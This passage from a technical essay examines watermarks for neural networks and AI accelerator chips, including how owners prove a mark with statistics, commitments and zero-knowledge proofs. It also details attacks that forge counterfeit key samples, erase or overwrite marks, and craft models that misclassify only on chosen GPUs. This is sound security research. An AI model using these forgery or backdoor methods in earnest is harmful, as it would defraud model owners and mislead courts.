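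### What an unchanged accuracy can hide

Opposite changes can cancel in an accuracy figure, as they did with *DeepAuth*. This also happens when models are compressed, for instance by storing the weights with fewer digits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models with nearly the original accuracy had many "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

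*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right.

Across all the comparisons, the typical share of flips was about five times the typical accuracy difference. This ratio may not apply to marked chips, because compression changes nearly all of a model's weights and a mark changes few operations. But *DeepHardMark*'s figures don't rule out a similar ratio. If a classifier with 93% accuracy shows a difference of 0.68 points, anywhere from 0.68% to about 15% of its answers could have changed.

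The zeros for signature alignment are better evidence because they cover 751 successful marks, and corrected answers and new errors are very unlikely to have cancelled out in nearly every one. Clements and Lao also write that the marks had no impact on any tested model's predictions, which suggests that no answers changed.

How rare must changed answers be if 5,000 images show none? Suppose that the marked and unmarked chips disagree on a share $d$ of all images. The chance that $n$ random images show no disagreement is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

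$$d = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 5,000 test images gets a changed answer, the disagreement rate is at most 0.06%, with 95% confidence. A service that classifies a million similar images a day could still give up to 600 changed answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, the designer would have to test three million images without a single change.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, advises readers to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. A thorough test of a chip would compare the scores as well as the labels. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, includes a measure called answer shift, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' label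 probabilities. It reveals changes too small to alter an answer.

The limit of 0.06% applies only to the tested network and to images like those in the test. Customers bring their own networks, but besides the key models, Clements and Lao tested only one ResNet on these chips. If we treat it as a random draw from all the networks that customers might run, then $n = 1$, and the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of networks that the mark affects. The effect varied more than tenfold across the seven networks in the *DeepHardMark* experiment, which are a better sample.

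A designer who wants to promise customers that their accuracy won't suffer needs a different kind of test. As Singh points out, failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent, because a small enough test never finds anything. The designer should instead choose a margin $m$ in advance and test whether the difference is smaller than that. If one chip is right and the other wrong on a share $p$ of the images, and there is no true difference in accuracy, then the number of images that gives the test an 80% chance of success is

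$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\,\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2$$

For $p = 1\%$ and a margin of half a point, this comes to about 2,500 images, more than twice *DeepHardMark*'s 1,000. For a margin of a tenth of a point, it is about 62,000, more than the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set.

### Proving that a block is otherwise unchanged

Testing can miss a rare fault, but equivalence-checking software can give the designer a proof for a single functional block. It connects two circuits to the same inputs and either finds an input that makes their outputs differ or proves that none exists.

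Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EquivFusion*, used this method to compare a PyTorch program with a circuit made of gates. Both multiply two short lists of 8-bit numbers and add up the products. With 8-bit results, the software proved that the two always agree. With 32-bit results, it found a case where they differ, because the circuit handled the signs of intermediate numbers differently. Zhu and colleagues note that ordinary simulation can miss such mismatches.

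A marked block fails this check by design. For the multiplier from the previous section, the software would report that 2 times 11 gives 22 in one circuit and 54 in the other. But the designer can exclude the trigger patterns and run the check again. If $O$ is the original block, $M$ the marked one and $T$ the set of trigger patterns, the claim to prove is

$$M(a,w) = O(a,w) \quad\text{for all } (a,w)\notin T$$

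This is the exact form of Clements and Lao's condition, but applied to a block's inputs instead of to images. A proof would rule out mistakes such as a trigger that doesn't depend on one of its input wires. Clements and Lao don't report such a check.

It should be feasible to check this. Gorodecky (2026), in *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout*, redesigned the multiply-accumulate unit of a very small accelerator. The unit takes in three 8-bit numbers, so Gorodecky could simulate all 16.8 million combinations and obtain a formal proof that the new unit gives the same results as the original. The proof covers every value the unit's storage cells can hold, so it applies at each step of a long sum.

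Many accelerators keep a 32-bit running total, which raises the number of combinations to about $2.8\times10^{14}$. At a million per second, simulating them all would take nine years, so the designer would have to rely on the proof. Multipliers are hard for this kind of software to check, but those in accelerators are usually small. *ReVEAL* (2025) lists checking times from under a second to about 16 minutes for much larger 128-bit multipliers.

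Even with a proof about the blocks, customers don't know how often their own networks will produce a trigger pattern. To prove that no image can produce one, the software would have to analyze all of a network's multiplications together. *RTLREX* (2026), a method for reconstructing circuit descriptions, already splits its proof into smaller parts for a circuit that adds up 13 products, and an image classifier has millions of products. In practice, somebody has to run the customer's network on sample data and count how often the patterns appear. The customer can't do this without knowing the patterns, which the owner has good reason to keep secret.

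### Unmarked chips differ too

Even two unmarked chips don't always give identical results. Most networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so every addition may involve rounding, and the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

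Different chips split large calculations differently, so they add numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the result. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation whose exact answer was 1, but which gave 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an Nvidia H100. Such deviations rarely change a label, because two labels would need almost equal scores, but an attacker can craft a model in which the deviations do change it.

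Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding, but the order of additions and subtractions can still change the result. The unit that Gorodecky studied replaces any result above 127 with 127. Starting from 100, adding 50 and then subtracting 50 gives 77, while subtracting first gives 100.

These differences also affect the success rates. A trigger needs an exact match, and Clements and Lao took their patterns from a simulation in PyTorch. If the real accelerator adds numbers in a different order, the last bits of the results may differ and the trigger may not fire on the key sample. A designer can avoid this by simulating the accelerator's arithmetic bit for bit.

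*Sirius-Tiamat* offers a sensible standard for "unchanged". It measures a noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently, and counting how many answers change. A chip designer could likewise run the same networks on several unmarked accelerators. If these disagree with one another more often than the marked chip disagrees with its unmarked version, customers have little reason to mind the mark. Clements and Lao don't report such a comparison.

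Rounding shifts many numbers by a tiny amount, whereas a mark leaves nearly all numbers exactly right but can change a few by a lot, as when it turns 22 into 54. To measure the mark's effect alone, the designer should compare the chip with an unmarked version of the same design, which rounds and adds in the same way.

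## How does an owner prove that the mark is there?

To show that someone copied a marked model, the owner submits the key samples to the suspect model and counts the answers that match the chosen labels. A short formula gives the chance that an unrelated model would match as often. To show that someone copied a marked chip, the owner runs the key model on the suspect chip and shows that it gives an answer unmarked chips don't. No formula gives the chance that an unmarked chip would produce that answer by accident, so the owner has to measure how often this happens.

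### The procedure for a model

The owner has to prepare the proof before releasing the model. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the owner draws the key samples and their labels at random and computes a separate commitment for each of them:

$$c = \text{Com}(x, r)$$

Here $x$ is a key sample or a label, and $r$ is a random string that the owner keeps secret. The string is necessary because there are so few labels. Without it, anyone could compute the commitment for all ten labels of a ten-class classifier and see which one matches. The owner publishes the commitments with a time stamp.

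When a suspect model is found, the owner gives the judge the key samples, the labels and the random strings. The judge recomputes the commitments, compares them with the published ones and checks the date. The judge then submits the key samples to the suspect model and counts how many answers match the labels. The owner's record of the answers would be weak evidence, since the owner could have made it up.

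A thief may have adapted the model to a task with other labels. Adi and colleagues simulated this by retraining a marked CIFAR-10 classifier on a different collection of images. They then put back the original output layer, which they needed to read the old labels, and the classifier still gave the chosen label for 72 of the 100 key samples. An owner who can reach the model only through an online service can't replace that layer.

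### How many key samples are necessary?

Suppose a classifier has $L$ labels and an unrelated model matches each chosen label with probability $1/L$. The unrelated model will match about $N/L$ of $N$ key samples, but to pass the test it has to match all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of them.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can carry it. If $N$ independent trials each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that the share of successes reaches $p+t$ is at most $e^{-2t^2N}$. In this case $p = 1/L$ and $t = 1-\varepsilon-1/L$. If the owner wants the chance of an accidental pass to be at most $2^{-n}$, the condition is

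$$e^{-2N(1-\varepsilon-1/L)^2} \le 2^{-n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{n\ln 2}{2\,(1-\varepsilon-1/L)^2}$$

Cryptographers often choose $n = 128$, which makes the chance about $3\times10^{-39}$. With ten labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bracket is 0.8 and the formula gives 69.3, so the owner needs 70 key samples. With two labels and the same $\varepsilon$, the bracket is 0.4 and the owner needs 278. The table gives the number for other cases.

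| Labels | No errors allowed | 10% errors allowed | 30% errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 178 | 278 | 1,110 |
| 10 | 55 | 70 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 55 | 91 |

Adi and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality, but their paper misprints the bound as $n\ln 2/(1/L+\varepsilon-1)$. The denominator is negative for any sensible choice of $\varepsilon$, so for ten labels the formula gives a minimum of about −111 key samples. Reversing the sign doesn't fully correct it, because the square and the factor of 2 are also missing. With only the sign corrected, the formula gives 222 key samples for two labels, and the chance of an accidental pass is then about $2^{-122}$. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, because 100 images are more than enough for ten or more labels.

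Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but generous. The exact chance of at least $m$ accidental matches is

$$P(X\ge m)=\sum_{j=m}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\Bigl(\frac1L\Bigr)^{j}\Bigl(1-\frac1L\Bigr)^{N-j}$$

By this formula, 48 key samples are already enough for ten labels and 10% errors.

### Where to set the threshold

An owner can also choose an acceptable risk of a false match and calculate how many matches the suspect must reach. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, where they marked classifiers that represent inputs and classes as very long vectors. In their procedure, a secret key generates 50 artificial inputs with random labels, and the owner commits to the key or to the resulting pairs before deployment.

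With ten labels, 14 matches out of 50 are enough to keep the risk of a false positive below one in a thousand. With 26 labels the threshold is 8, and with six labels it is 18. To check the formula, Poursiami and colleagues ran 36,000 tests per dataset with keys unrelated to the tested model. On the two datasets with ten labels, the reported rates correspond to about 5 and 15 false positives, compared with the formula's prediction of about 10.

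These thresholds are far below the 90% required by $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so an owner can still confirm a mark that has been damaged. A suspect model that matches only 25 of 50 labels fails the 90% test, but an unrelated model with ten labels would match that many only about once in a trillion attempts. Poursiami and colleagues also ran marked classifiers on an FPGA and caused arithmetic errors by lowering the voltage and raising the clock speed. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 95% to 73% and matches fell from 50 to 31, which was still enough to confirm the mark easily. At a still higher clock speed, matches fell to about 6, but the classifier was then too inaccurate to be worth stealing, with only 21% of digits correct.

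A one-in-a-thousand risk of a false alarm may be acceptable if the owner already has reason to suspect a particular model. But an owner who screens a thousand online services at that level should expect up to one false alarm on average. It would make sense to screen with a few key samples, then use fresh ones and a much stricter threshold to prove the claim to a judge.

The owner should also run the test before releasing the model. The simplest classifier in the study, which adds up the vectors of each class in one pass, matched only 3 to 8 labels, about what chance would produce, even though the key samples made up 1% of its training data. Two classifiers whose training corrects their errors matched 48 to 50.

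### Why the labels must be random

The calculation assumes that the key samples and labels were fixed independently of the suspect model. To meet this condition, Adi and colleagues assume that a model labels abstract images at random, which real networks may not do. Poursiami and colleagues instead rely on the owner's random draw of the labels. If the owner drew them evenly from ten classes, even a model that answers "bird" to every abstract image matches each label with probability 1/10, because about a tenth of the labels are "bird".

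The judge therefore needs a reason to believe that the draw was random. A commitment shows when the labels were fixed but not how the owner picked them. Someone who studied similar models and chose labels those models tend to give would get more matches than the formula predicts. Generating the pairs from a short key with a public program makes such choices harder. Somebody else can also draw the secrets. In *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for language models, a registration authority picks a random key and the texts for the later test when the owner registers the model.

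The formula also requires the matches to be independent of one another, so it doesn't work for a pattern mark, such as a small square in the corner that always leads to class 0. A network that happens to assign class 0 to any picture with that square would match seventy such pictures as easily as one. The owner of a pattern mark should instead run the pictures through many unmarked models and count how often the models give the chosen answer.

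Owners of language models face the same problem, since there is no list of $L$ possible replies. Xiong and colleagues compare the suspect's reply with the expected text and accept the claim if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The risk of a false match depends on how often an unmarked model's reply passes that threshold, which only tests can measure. They argue that the number of possible keys, about $10^{38}$, rules out false claims, but it only makes it unlikely that two owners draw the same key.

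### The procedure for a chip

For a chip, Clements and Lao describe a two-stage test. The owner first runs openly available networks on the suspect chip and shows that it behaves like unmarked hardware. The owner then reveals the key model and the key sample and shows that the chip gives the wrong answer when it runs them.

The first stage rules out a defect, because a defective chip also gives wrong answers. Passing it doesn't show who designed the chip, since any accelerator that works properly will pass. All the evidence of copying comes from the wrong answer in the second stage.

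The host (whoever runs the suspect chip) must accept customers' networks and run the key model unaltered. A cloud service might merge some of the model's steps or store its numbers with fewer bits to save time. Either change can alter the bits that enter a functional block, and the trigger circuits need an exact match.

The test also requires the mapping of operations to hardware blocks to stay the same. Clements and Lao fix this mapping in their simulations, but on a real accelerator it depends partly on the software that prepares a network for the chip. If the pirate's software assigns operations differently, the targeted operation may run on a block without a trigger, and the key model will give its normal answer. A pirate who copied the chip probably copied its software as well, since writing a replacement is a lot of work, but a failed test still doesn't show that the chip is unmarked.

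The judge also needs a trustworthy reference. The owner can simulate the design without the marking circuits or load it onto an FPGA, but the owner is a party to the dispute. Chips from other manufacturers provide a more neutral reference, although they may round numbers differently. An independent expert could build the reference from the owner's design files and compare it with chips from several manufacturers.

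Clements and Lao don't mention a commitment, but the owner needs one here too. The owner should make it before sending the design to the foundry, and it should cover the key model's weights, the key sample and the label. Otherwise the other side can argue that the owner searched for a network and a picture that happen to make the suspect chip err.

### What a single key sample can prove

The definition of a marked chip allows any number of key samples. But in their experiments, Clements and Lao computed each mark for one key model and one key sample, so the owner of such a chip can show only one wrong answer.

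How strong is this evidence? The figure of $1/L$ doesn't apply, because an unmarked chip doesn't choose a label at random. It almost always gives the key model's normal answer. For an accidental match, the chip has to deviate on this particular picture, and the deviation has to produce the chosen label:

$$P(\text{accidental match}) = P(\text{deviation}) \times \frac{1}{L-1}$$

If the owner drew the label at random from the wrong ones, an unmarked accelerator that deviates from the normal answer has a 1/9 chance of giving that label for CIFAR-10 and a 1/999 chance for ImageNet. The owner has to measure the chance of a deviation. If the owner tries the key sample on 20 kinds of unmarked accelerator, chosen at random, and all of them give the normal answer, the chance of a deviation is at most 14%, with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two chances gives a chance of an accidental match of at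 most one in 65 for CIFAR-10 and about one in 7,000 for ImageNet.

Signature alignment probably weakens this argument because it moves the picture closer to the boundary with the chosen wrong label. If an unmarked chip deviates on such a picture, it will most likely output that label. The factor of 1/999 then no longer applies, and the owner can rely only on the measurements.

More key samples would make the proof much stronger. Suppose the owner draws ten independent labels for a ten-class key model. Even an unmarked chip unusual enough to deviate on all ten key samples would match every label only once in about 3.5 billion cases. With 1,000 classes, three key samples give odds of one in a billion. Ten signature-aligned marks would probably add only about 0.01% to the area of TinyTPU, the small test design, so area is no reason to stop at one. Clements and Lao haven't tested how several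 marks on the same chip affect each other or the customers' networks.

Some services return the scores for all labels along with the winning label. The owner could then simulate the marked chip exactly, commit to the scores it should give, and compare them with the suspect's. A thousand scores that agree to the last digit would be much stronger evidence than one matching label. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would require the host to run the key model exactly as in the simulation.

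### Why showing the key spends it

If an owner shows the key samples, a thief can use them to erase the mark by retraining. Adi and colleagues accept this risk for disputes before a trustworthy judge. Xiong and colleagues think it is more serious, because a thief who loses one lawsuit can pass the revealed prompts and responses to another thief, who removes the mark before the next lawsuit.

In a remote test, even a judge who keeps the key samples secret can't hide them from the host of the suspect model, because the host receives each one as an ordinary query. A pirate can't retrain a chip's circuits, but can recognise the key model the next time someone uploads it.

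Adi and colleagues propose that the owner embed several trigger sets and reveal a different one in each dispute. The owner can also split a single list of 100 images, because every image and every label has its own commitment. For example, the owner could divide the list into five subsets of 20 and require 18 matches in each dispute. An unrelated model with ten labels would then pass with a probability of about $1.6\times10^{-16}$, which should be low enough to convince a court. The subsets would run out after five disputes. The owner can embed more images from the start, but Adi and colleagues warn that too many will reduce the model's accuracy.

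In *ChainMarks* (2025), the owner derives the key samples from a secret seed along a cryptographic chain and gives the seed to a trusted third party, who counts how many of the model's outputs match the expected labels. Anyone who has the seed can generate all the key samples, so the owner cannot keep any of them secret from the third party.

iSeal avoids the limit by training a language model to decode. A secret encoder scrambles a text, and the marked model has learned to recover the original text with some redundancy added, so that a judge can still read a partly altered reply. In every dispute, the judge scrambles a different text. A thief who has seen a few pairs can train the model on those, but Xiong and colleagues designed the encoder so that a few pairs reveal nothing useful about others. They report that all 12 marked language models passed the test, even after more than ten kinds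 of attack. The judge and the authority both have access to the encoder, so its secrecy depends on them.

With the signature-checking mark of Ngo and colleagues, the owner could also create a fresh key sample for every dispute by signing a new picture. But as described earlier, a thief who has the file can remove the checker.

### Proving a match without showing the key

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the owner would prove that they know key samples and labels that match the published commitments, and that the model gives the chosen labels for nearly all of those samples. Anyone could check the proof without learning the key samples.

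Adi and colleagues sketch such a proof. The owner's claim is meaningful only if the chosen labels are wrong, and a person has to look at the pictures to confirm this, so the owner must reveal some of them. For a security level of $n = 128$, the owner commits to 512 pictures with labels. A hash, a short digest computed from all the commitments, then determines which pictures the owner must reveal, on average half. Anyone can inspect those, and the owner embeds only the remaining, hidden pictures in the model.

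All 512 labels are supposed to be wrong. If more than 128 were correct, the chance that all of the correct ones would stay hidden is below $2^{-128}$, because each label has an even chance of being revealed. So if the inspection finds no correct label, at least about half of the 256 hidden labels are almost certainly wrong.

*ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a working system for a different kind of mark, a string of bits hidden in a network's intermediate results. The owner reads the bits by running secret inputs through the network up to the marked layer. The proof shows, without revealing the inputs or the bits, that this calculation gives the right result. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, a desktop computer took 45 seconds to produce the proof and 29 milliseconds to check it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it took 11 seconds and 1 millisecond. Each proof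 is about 127 bytes long.

In both tests, the mark was in the first hidden layer, so the proof did not have to cover the rest of the network. A proof about key samples has to cover every layer, for dozens of pictures. Sheybani and colleagues needed 19 seconds to prove a product of two 128-by-128 matrices, which takes about 2 million multiplications. An 18-layer ImageNet classifier needs nearly 2 billion multiplications per picture. At that speed, a proof for 70 key samples would take about two weeks, if the computer had enough memory. Newer proof systems are faster, so this is a rough upper estimate.

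The bigger obstacle is that everyone who checks the proof needs the suspect model's weights. This is fine for a model that the thief has published, but a thief who runs an online service keeps the weights private. Two further conditions matter:

- A trusted party has to generate the keys for making and checking proofs, and must do so again whenever the calculation changes.
- The claimant must have committed to the mark beforehand. Sheybani and colleagues assume that claimants follow the rules, but a dishonest one could run arbitrary inputs through any model and declare the resulting bits to be the mark.

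For a private model, the owner and the host could use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The owner would contribute the key samples and the host the weights. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, an overview by Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), mentions a system that has run image classifiers with over 100 layers this way. But the host would have to cooperate and prove that it contributed the same weights its service uses. A court might be able to order this.

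Adi and colleagues left an efficient zero-knowledge proof for their mark as an open problem in 2018, and no working system for key samples seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Jandali and colleagues describe the step to large language models as work in progress. The newer systems solve the easier problem of proving that a text or an image carries a mark. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) does this for three watermarks on generated text. Its proof only has to show that someone hashed the words with the secret key and counted correctly, so it doesn't need to run a neural network. *PP-Mark* (2026) does something similar for generated images, also without repeating the generation process inside the proof.

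### Real disputes

So far, researchers have mostly cited lawsuits as a reason to develop better tests. Duan and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary case in which a court asks for the secret key and an eavesdropper obtains it. Sheybani and colleagues worry about an owner who has to show the key to several parties before a trial. Neither group describes a real case decided by such a test.

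Clements and Lao mention a September 2023 conviction in South Korea over the theft of chip technology from the memory manufacturer SK Hynix. They cite it as evidence that chip piracy happens and don't suggest that a watermark played any part in the case.

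## Could someone without a valid mark pass the same test?

At least for models, someone without a valid mark can pass the same test by preparing pictures that fool many separately trained models, registering them early, and later using them to claim a model that somebody else built. Thieves can also add a second mark to a stolen model or find counterfeit key samples for it, but a dated commitment by the owner settles most of those disputes. For chips, a claimant could probably exploit rounding differences between unmarked devices, although nobody seems to have tried this in an ownership test.

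### A second mark on a stolen model

A thief who has a marked model can train it on a trigger set of their own. The model then gives the chosen answers on both trigger sets, so the owner and the thief both pass the test. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that the judge break the tie by asking each side for a similarly accurate model without any mark. The owner can hand over the version from before the mark was added, which the thief never had.

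An owner who trained the mark in from the start has no such version either. But the owner can still show a model that contains only the owner's mark, whereas the thief's models contain both marks. *SSL-WM* (2022), a scheme for marking pre-trained image networks, relies on this comparison. Dated commitments also identify the owner, whose commitment is older.

These remedies fail if the thief removes the owner's mark before adding another. Lee and colleagues started with 55 marked models covering 11 schemes and five datasets. They trained new models on the marked models' answers, which often erased the mark, and then embedded their own trigger set. In 24 cases, the new model matched the thief's key samples at least 20 percentage points more often than the owner's, and its accuracy fell by no more than 5%. In 21 of these, the gap was at least 60 points. The owner still has the older commitment,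 but the model no longer gives the committed answers.

### Counterfeit key samples

A thief can also leave the model unchanged and search for inputs that already produce suitable answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the thief takes pictures of apples and changes them almost imperceptibly until the stolen model labels each one "airplane". The thief uses gradient descent, as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. The thief then claims that the pictures are an old trigger set.

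In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) forged sets of key samples for which the marked models gave every expected label. The search took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the original training time, and didn't need the original training data. When they fine-tuned the models for other tasks, the forged key samples survived slightly better than the genuine ones, so a judge can't identify the real mark by its durability.

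A forger needs the finished model, so the forgeries can't predate a commitment the owner made before release. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, knew of no model with a timestamp. Without a timestamp, anybody can make up a trigger set for any model they can query, whether or not they stole it.

### Key samples for models that don't exist yet

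Liu and colleagues then make the task harder by requiring the claimant to commit to the key samples before anyone has trained the accused model, so the claimant knows nothing about it. The claimant relies on adversarial examples, because a picture altered to fool one network often fools others too.

The claimant trains a model $F_0$ and several helper models $F_1, \dots, F_m$ on similar data, then takes 100 photographs and picks a wrong label $y$ for each. A program repeatedly adjusts each photograph $x$:

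$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\Bigl(x - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\Bigl[\mathcal{L}(F_0(x),y)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(F_i(x),y)\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

Each step moves every pixel a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely across all the models. The clip function keeps each pixel within 16 brightness levels of its original value, so people still recognise the picture. In some schemes, the claimant can also accept whichever wrong label is easiest to produce.

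The claimant commits to the pictures, the labels and $F_0$. Later, somebody else trains a model for the same task, and it makes the same mistakes. Every check succeeds because the labels are wrong, the commitment is older than the accused model, and both models give the chosen answers. The timestamp shows only when the claimant chose the pictures, so it doesn't rule out other models giving the same answers.

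Adi and colleagues proved that nobody can claim a model they have never seen, but their proof covers only ordinary photographs and abstract images. The altered photographs are neither, and accurate models get them wrong in a predictable way.

### How often the false claims succeeded

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and tested six, of which four were watermarks and two were fingerprints. The watermarks were Adi and colleagues' scheme; EWE, which ties the mark to features that ordinary pictures use; a "blind" watermark, whose key samples look like ordinary pictures; and DAWN, which changes a few of an online service's answers. The fingerprints were Lukas and colleagues' scheme and dataset inference.

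The table shows how many of the 100 false key samples an innocent model matched. The number in brackets is the strictest threshold Liu and colleagues considered, which was the lowest match rate among genuine copies of a marked or fingerprinted model. For CIFAR-10 and a ten-class selection from ImageNet, the accused model differed from the claimant's in both architecture and training pictures. The last column is for Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces.

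| Scheme | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet, ten classes (%) | Amazon Rekognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3 (48) | 72.6 (32) | 68.4 (59) |
| EWE | 69.3 (64) | 87.6 (63) | 68.0 (2) |
| Blind watermark | 94.3 (100) | 72.6 (100) | 68.4 (56) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (76) | 87.6 (82) | 68.0 (45) |
| Lukas and colleagues | 94.3 (87) | 72.6 (46) | 68.4 (36) |

Twelve of these 15 claims beat the strictest threshold. Liu and colleagues name only the blind watermark as an exception, but in their results DAWN also withstood the claim on CIFAR-10. All 15 beat the more lenient threshold that they consider the most realistic, which is the average for unrelated models and copies. Claims against dataset inference, which uses a different score, always succeeded.

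The Amazon result is the weakest. The task has only two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time, and a 68.4% match would fail the 90% test from the previous section. But a judge can't solve the problem by raising the threshold. With the scheme by Adi and colleagues, a genuine copy of a CIFAR-10 model matched as few as 48 key samples, while the innocent model matched 94 false ones. Any threshold low enough to catch that copy would also flag the innocent model as a copy.

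The attack needs few resources. For CIFAR-10, training ten helper models took about three hours on one graphics processor, and altering the pictures took 14 minutes. Even a claimant's model with 75% accuracy was good enough to beat the lenient threshold of every scheme against a model with 86.3% accuracy. The claimant does need training data similar to the accused developer's, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

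### What would stop such claims?

The most practical remedy they discuss is for the judge to train several independent models, run the claimant's key samples on them, and reject the claim if these models also match. This should separate the two kinds of key sample well, because unrelated CIFAR-10 models matched at most 10% of the genuine ones in the scheme by Adi and colleagues. Training large language models for this test is too expensive, but a judge could use other developers' published models instead.

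A claimant could query the judge's models over repeated disputes and learn to make key samples that do not produce a match on them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting disputes or charging for them. The check also depends on timestamps, because without them the claimant can tailor the key samples to match on the accused model but not on the judge's models.

The judge could instead choose the key samples, as the registration authority in iSeal does, since the attack depends on the claimant choosing them. The owner of a watermarked model would then have to involve the judge before each release, even though few releases will lead to a dispute, whereas a fingerprint requires the judge only when a dispute arises. The remedy doesn't work for DAWN, where customers' queries become the key samples. Customers could sign their queries to stop the claimant from altering them, but a claimant could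 collude with a customer.

A cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the marking procedure would not rule out a false watermark claim, because the claimant can pick adversarial pictures before the procedure starts. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the claimant's model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

Innocent developers can also protect themselves by training on adversarial examples, but this takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training and makes their models less accurate. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the matches from 94.3% to 32.5% and accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Even 32.5% is above the lenient threshold of 29% for the scheme by Adi and colleagues.

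Newer watermarks restrict which key samples a claimant can use. In *ChainMarks*, the owner starts from a secret seed $K$ and computes each picture from the one before with a hash function $F$:

$$B_L = F(K), \qquad B_{i-1} = F(B_i)$$

The labels come from the owner's digital signature. Changing one pixel of $B_i$ turns $B_{i-1}$ into a completely different picture, so a forger can't improve the pictures step by step and can only try one seed after another. Guessing won't work against a strict threshold. But if a judge accepted 14 matches out of 50, as in the previous section's example, a forger with access to the model would probably need only a few thousand seeds, so a lenient threshold still requires a timestamp.

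*Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (2022) links the labels instead of the pictures, so each label depends on its position in the list and on the previous key sample. With $C$ labels and $N$ key samples, the paper puts the chance that an innocent model matches a fixed list at $C^{-N}$. This assumes independent matches, which adversarial examples are designed to avoid. A forger could probably go through the list in order, altering each picture to fit its label before calculating the next label.

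*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some fingerprinting methods only check whether two models respond alike, so a claimant can register very easy pictures on which all good models agree. With one method, such pictures made unrelated models look more similar to the claimant's model than real copies did. FIT-Print instead requires the responses to match a registered 256-bit pattern, such as a logo, with at most 31.6% of the bits wrong. It recognised all 48 copies and raised no false alarm in 144 tests on unrelated models. When Shao and colleagues acted as a claimant and included unrelated models in the search, the error rates on such models barely changed.

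One version of FIT-Print still seems vulnerable to a simpler trick. It reads each bit from a pair of pictures, as 1 if the model responds to both similarly and −1 if it doesn't. A claimant could register the same photograph twice for every 1 and photographs of two different dog breeds for every −1. Any good classifier of dog breeds would then produce the logo. To prevent this, the verifier would have to limit how much the two pictures may differ.

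### Making an unmarked chip deviate

Adversarial examples alone can't produce a false claim against a chip. A picture that the key model misclassifies is misclassified on both the suspect chip and the reference, but the test requires their outputs to differ.

Clements and Lao note that someone might find or generate other inputs that trigger a real mark. They consider a chance discovery very unlikely because the marks barely affect accuracy. This argument doesn't cover a deliberate search, and they call for research on methods for conducting one. But a stranger who found such an input could only claim a chip that carries the owner's mark, and the owner's commitment would predate the stranger's claim.

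An unmarked chip passing the test is a bigger worry, because of the rounding differences between chips described earlier. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that a selected picture got different labels on different unmodified Nvidia processors. They changed each model until two labels had almost equal scores for that picture, then made further small changes until the rounding differences determined which label it got. The models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

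This worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of processors. The researchers could also make one chosen processor give a wrong label while all the others gave the right one. This succeeded in 64% to 99% of attempts, depending on the model and the processor.

Möller and colleagues' result suggests a way to cheat in an ownership test, though they don't discuss such tests and nobody appears to have tested this inference. In Clements and Lao's procedure, the claimant supplies the key model. A dishonest claimant could rent time on somebody else's chip and prepare a key model that gives a wrong answer only on that chip. The chip would pass the first stage because it runs ordinary networks normally. In the second stage it would give the "secret" wrong answer, although it contains no mark.

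The experiments used processors that work with floating-point numbers. An accelerator that works with whole numbers leaves much less room for this trick.

### Which safeguards would help?

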